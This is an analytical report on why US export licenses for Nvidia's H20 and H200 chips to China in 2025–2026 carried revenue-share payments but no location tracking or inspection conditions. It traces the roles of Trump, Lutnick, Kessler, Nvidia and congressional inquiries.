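Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser who helped write the Action Plan, said on August 5 that the government was discussing software or physical changes that would make chips easier to locate (The Star, *US explores better location trackers for AI chips, official says*, 2025). Digital Watch's *The US considers chip tracking to prevent smuggling to China* adds that officials had not yet talked directly with Nvidia or AMD about the changes. Huang met Trump on August 6.

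No public evidence shows that officials proposed a verification condition for the H20 or H200 in 2025 and then rejected it. Press accounts of Huang's and Teter's testimony describe talks about rates, not tracking. Officials may still have made such a proposal without it becoming public, because BIS keeps licenses confidential and Huang remembered little about his meetings.

Officials may never have compared the two conditions. Kratsios and the Action Plan presented tracking as a way to catch smugglers, while the talks with Huang concerned legal sales. Even in 2026, the administration had issued no formal position on the Chip Security Act, although Legis1 describes the administration's posture as favorable.

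### A visible return for the president

Trump bargained over both rates in person. According to Cameron, Huang testified that the president saw the H200 sales as an "opportunity for the United States." Evans reports that Teter said the administration wanted more money for the Treasury from the sales. A president can announce a percentage in one sentence, but an inspection program is much harder to present as a win because its main benefit is that buyers do not divert chips.

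Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth College, told Gordon at the time of the H20 deal that export decisions now rested on "political whim and personalist politics" instead of careful calculations about Chinese military power.

The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel supports her view. Eleven days after Trump confirmed the 15 percent arrangement, the administration announced that it would take 9.9 percent of Intel, plus warrants to buy more shares. The government's leverage came from federal grants for chip factories, which were not supposed to cost Intel's shareholders any ownership. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) quotes Intel board materials from a shareholder lawsuit. According to the materials, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation."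 The materials also contain the warning that "rejection will have consequences."

Intel and Nvidia both needed something from the Commerce Department, and in both cases Trump wanted a financial return. But Nvidia had more room to resist. Huang bargained the H200 rate down from 50 percent to 25. Nvidia also refused to pay the 15 percent on the H20 and faced no known penalty, and Trump approved the H200, a much stronger chip, four months after the H20 deal.

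The administration now holds stakes in 41 private businesses, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026). In December 2026, Trump told the New York Post that he had thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia and "maybe I should do it." White House officials described the idea as serious, though Cameron reports that Trump had not yet raised it with Nvidia. It may come to nothing, since officials also said that he often airs such ideas, according to EFN's *Uppgifter* (2026).

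A stake in Nvidia would let the government benefit from all of the company's profits, while the duty brings in money only from certain chips. If a tracking requirement drove Chinese buyers away, it would also lower the value of the government's shares.

Trump's wish for a return explains the revenue share better than it explains the missing verification, since he could have asked Huang for both at the same meeting. The unpaid 15 percent suggests that he wanted a deal to announce more than he wanted the revenue. If he had mainly wanted the money, he would have had someone write the regulation that Nvidia's lawyer said was missing. By January 2026, however, the administration had created a way to collect its share, so it evidently cared about the money too.

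### A rate in one meeting

Two people can agree on a revenue share just by settling on a percentage, but to agree on verification they have to decide what counts as proof, who does the checking, how often, and what happens when a buyer refuses.

The Trump administration announced the charge on H200 sales faster than it explained the security conditions. Trump announced the 25 percent charge five days after he met Huang on December 3, 2025. He also said the conditions of the sales would allow for "continued strong National Security." A month later, nobody outside the administration knew what that meant, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department answered questions about it, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

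BIS was also short of the staff it would need. In June 2025, Kessler asked Congress for money to go from 12 to 30 overseas export control officers, who check that foreign companies follow the rules. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) puts the whole request at $303 million. Only $6 million of that, about 2 percent, was for specialized engineers and technical experts. By January 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, had said that the loss of such experts had "significantly undermined" the agency's ability to run export controls.

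But a basic inspection program for the H200 would not have been very large. BIS had approved around ten Chinese buyers by July 2026. If each buyer had three data centers and inspectors visited every data center twice a year, they would make about 60 visits a year. The twelve officers responsible for American exports worldwide could not easily have added those visits to their work, but BIS could have required exporters to hire private auditors, as it required them to hire laboratories. Getting the auditors into the data centers would have been the bigger difficulty.

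The payment also took time to put into practice. The government needed five weeks, a BIS rule, a presidential proclamation and Customs guidance before it could collect the 25 percent. BIS could have used the same rule to require buyers to admit inspectors. Trump said he and Huang settled the 15 percent rate in a single conversation, but that rate produced nothing the government could enforce.

The speed of the announcement probably weakened verification, because once Trump had publicly promised the H200 sales, BIS could not easily threaten to refuse them all. When Nvidia and its customers proposed edits to Kessler's conditions in early 2026, they knew the president wanted the sales to go ahead.

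### What Nvidia stood to lose

Nvidia could calculate how much a share of its China chip revenue would cost it, but it had much less idea how many customers would leave if its chips reported their location.

At the illustrative price of $30,000 and Nvidia's company-wide margin, a chip earns $22,500 in gross profit without the duty and $15,000 if Nvidia absorbs all of it. Suppose the government had required tracking instead of the duty, and a share x of sales had disappeared as a result. Nvidia would earn the same amount under either condition if

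$22,500 × (1 − x) = $15,000

which gives x = 1/3. Nvidia should therefore prefer the charge if it expects tracking to cost it more than a third of its Chinese sales. If customers pay part of the duty, an even smaller loss of sales would be enough. After the Chinese regulator's summons over suspected tracking functions, a loss of a third or more must have seemed quite possible.

According to BigGo Finance, Huang called the government's demand for a share unusual but said Nvidia would comply if the government enacted it properly and applied it across the industry. Teter's concern was detailed customer checks.

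No public evidence shows that Nvidia offered money to avoid tracking. Trump said he was the one who asked for payment on the H20, and Huang proposed 15 percent for the H200 only after Trump had first asked for 50 percent. Nvidia also doesn't oppose all tracking, since it now requires some foreign cloud companies to run its Fleet Intelligence software.

Nvidia may prefer checks that it controls. In October 2025, Teter called for Nvidia to stop supplying Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud provider, after Nvidia staff could not satisfactorily inspect one of Megaspeed's Malaysian sites. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia did not tell the US government about the block. It also did not automatically notify all the server makers that sell its chips, so Megaspeed could perhaps have tried to buy from one of them. Under a well-designed verification condition, BIS would have learned of the failed inspection.

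### Was the technology ready?

The chip industry's trade association made this argument against the Chip Security Act, and it is somewhat persuasive for 2025. Kratsios was describing changes that companies might make, not a system that was ready to use. Nvidia had also designed the H200 long before then, and its tracking software does not work well on that generation of chips.

Companies that sell security technology disagree. In June 2026, several signed a letter that called verification requirements "technically feasible" and "strategically necessary," according to NBC News' *Chips Security Act gains industry support letter*. The signers would probably profit from such requirements. Kip Levin, chief executive of one signer, the location-checking company GeoComply, said verification would give policymakers "the confidence to approve larger deals and broader exports," an argument that should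 have appealed to an administration that wanted sales.

Immature technology can explain why the licenses did not require location signals, but not why they required no other verification. Inspectors can count chips and read serial numbers without new hardware. American and Singaporean officials had inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, two months before the H20 deal, so the US government already knew how to conduct such a visit.

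### Beijing's expected refusal

The Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia six days before Huang met Trump in August 2025. Anyone in the White House considering tracking for the H20 would have known that Beijing would object.

The order of the negotiations may also have mattered. In July the administration had agreed to release the H20 as part of a deal on rare earths, about 90 percent of which come from China. Gordon writes that China's suspension of exports had frozen industries in the United States and Europe. Adding tracking after the deal would have changed what Beijing was getting, but Trump could charge Nvidia without asking anything more of China.

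This account is plausible, but no official is on record as giving it. The best evidence that a senior official worried about Beijing's reaction comes from more than a year later. In November 2026, Lutnick warned Trump that restrictions on companies suspected of diverting chips "will start a trade war with China," according to *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026).

Clearly, not everyone in the administration feared offending Beijing. Kratsios discussed tracking publicly five days after the summons, which he would hardly have done if the White House had dropped the idea to avoid offending China. Beijing also later blocked H200s that carried no tracking requirement, although American officials could not have known it would do so when they set the terms.

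### Selling to keep China dependent

Some officials thought the sales themselves were good for the United States. In July 2025, Lutnick told CNBC that he wanted to sell China "enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack." A month later, Bessent said the government did not want Huawei to build a "digital Belt and Road," a reference to China's program of building infrastructure abroad. David Sacks, the White House's lead official on AI, argued that selling advanced chips would discourage Huawei and other Chinese companies from redoubling their efforts to catch up.

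Caputo and Curi report that Huang largely convinced Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips keeps it dependent and stops it from developing its own.

Officials who believe that every chip sold makes China more dependent have a reason not to want verification, even if it were easy to get, because they would see a condition that discourages buyers as harmful. Diversion within China also seems less serious to them, since a company that gets the chips from someone else will still build its software around them.

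Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called the idea that sales would hold back Chinese competitors a "fantasy," according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. Whether or not he is right, the administration did not follow the idea consistently. The 25 percent charge and the cap at half of American sales both discourage buyers, whereas officials who cared only about keeping China dependent on American chips would have wanted the chips to be cheap.

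Still, the belief helps explain what the Commerce Department did in 2026. Caputo and Curi report that Trump approved action against suspected diversion of Nvidia chips in May, in August and on November 5. Each time, Lutnick and Kessler resisted. At the November meeting, the secretaries of state, defense and the treasury favored the restrictions, and Lutnick was the only holdout. Outside the Oval Office, he offered to "develop some options and come back."

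This account relies on six unnamed officials, some of whom were on the other side of the dispute. A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest. But the account is easier to believe because the department filed its new rule on remote access eleven days after the November 5 meeting, and BIS itself said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it.

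If the story is right, neither technology nor staffing was the main obstacle at the Commerce Department in 2026. The government does not need a new kind of chip to stop exports to a company it suspects of smuggling. Bessent's role also shows that an official could support both sales and enforcement. In August 2025 he wanted to extend the payment model to other industries, and by late 2026 he was leading the push for tighter controls.

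### The most likely explanation

The payment most likely came before verification because Trump conducted the talks himself and wanted something he could announce, and a percentage was the easiest term to settle directly with a chief executive. Nvidia preferred a cost it could calculate, which made agreement easier, but there is no sign that the company steered Trump away from verification.

Those reasons apply to August and December 2025 but do not explain the following year, when BIS had time to add inspections. The reluctance of Lutnick and Kessler better explains that period. Difficulty getting into Chinese data centers would have limited what inspectors could achieve, but the government could have asked for access as a condition of the licenses and apparently never did.

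### Criticism in Congress

Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, objected to the H20 sales before anyone mentioned a payment. At two events on July 22, 2025, he said that resuming them threatened American dominance in AI, according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). When the 15 percent payment became public, he said the government should not set a precedent that gave it an incentive to grant licenses.

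Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, told the Associated Press, "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either." He also argued that by putting a price on security concerns, the United States would signal to China and American allies that it would give up its principles "for the right fee."

Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, expected this kind of pushback to discourage further weakening of the controls. At least at first it did not, and Trump approved the H200 within four months.

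Lawmakers and former officials attacked that decision too, and at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in January 2026, witnesses and members called on the administration to reverse it. Pottinger said at the hearing that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

Most of these critics wanted the government to stop the sales, not supervise them better, which left few people in Congress asking for checks on the chips that BIS did license. The main verification bill, the Chip Security Act, drew most of its support as a measure against smuggling. Representative Jefferson Shreve's BIS STRENGTH Act addressed staffing. His spokesperson told Axios that the bill was meant to "add the manpower" the administration needed to make informed decisions.

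### The GAIN AI Act

Congress came close to setting its own condition on chip exports in 2025. The GAIN AI Act, which Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren promoted, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It included no payment or verification requirement. The Senate passed the act in October 2025 as part of its version of the defense bill for fiscal year 2026.

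Nvidia lobbied against the measure, and House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final bill. They released their text on December 7, 2025, one day before Trump announced the H200 sales. The measure would have required Nvidia to show, before shipping an H200 to China, that no American customer was waiting.

A similar idea reappeared five weeks later in the BIS rule, which makes exporters certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. BIS can change its own rule or apply it loosely, but it could not have waived a statute on its own. The defeat of the GAIN AI Act shows how well Nvidia could resist a condition that threatened its sales. It does not show that Congress had rejected verification, because the act would not have given the government a way to learn where the chips went after delivery.

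### The report on hurried approvals

The Information reported that Kessler hurried H200 approvals, sometimes over other departments' objections, though the timing is unclear. The report dates this to the "recent months" before November 2026, but BIS had already approved nearly 580,000 H200s by May. Kessler may have started earlier than the report suggests, or he may have been hurrying later applications. Stanciuc, who summarized the report for The Next Web, noted that her publication had not verified it.

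In July, Kessler asked Congress for a larger budget, which he said would let him hire more than 300 new enforcement officers, Legis1 reports. The $955 million Taylor found in duties on this class of chips is more than twice the $450 million BIS wanted for the whole year. This was enough to pay for much better supervision, but the money went to the Treasury, and BIS had to ask Congress for its budget separately.

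### The inquiries of November and December 2026

Congress began to investigate in earnest when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the H200 licensing records on November 19. Members of that committee and the China committee questioned Huang and Teter in early December. Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, and the House committees released his interview the next day, as ABC News' *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's closed-door testimony released* (2026) reports.

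Huang named Teter as the person responsible for export compliance at Nvidia, but Teter said that no single executive was in charge and that the sales, finance, legal and shipping departments shared the work. So for any condition that relies on Nvidia's own reports, BIS would first have to make the company name someone who answers for their accuracy.

White House lawyers emailed guidance to Huang's team before his interview, urging him to be "thoughtful" in his answers. They also said Trump did not plan to assert executive privilege, the president's power to keep some communications confidential. Teter's lawyers also received an instruction about executive privilege. According to Gooding, Teter said he had not read it and that it had not limited his answers.

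Moolenaar and Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, praised Teter's candor but saw "a clear need for further investigation as well as stronger export controls." They criticized Nvidia for helping Chinese companies negotiate the H200 security conditions. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang's testimony showed how far the administration had "put U.S. national security up for sale." He wants documents and testimony from Nvidia's directors and senior administration officials.

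The Justice Department has also subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026). Political Wire reports that Republican Senator Tom Cotton intends to pursue his own inquiry into the company even if it implicates Trump.

So far, the committees have learned more about the price than about the missing inspections, because they have questioned the seller but not the officials who wrote the license terms. Lutnick agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee, withdrew, and agreed again after its chairman, Tim Scott, threatened to subpoena him. He should be able to tell the senators whether anyone at the Commerce Department proposed checks inside China in 2025 and, if so, who decided against them.
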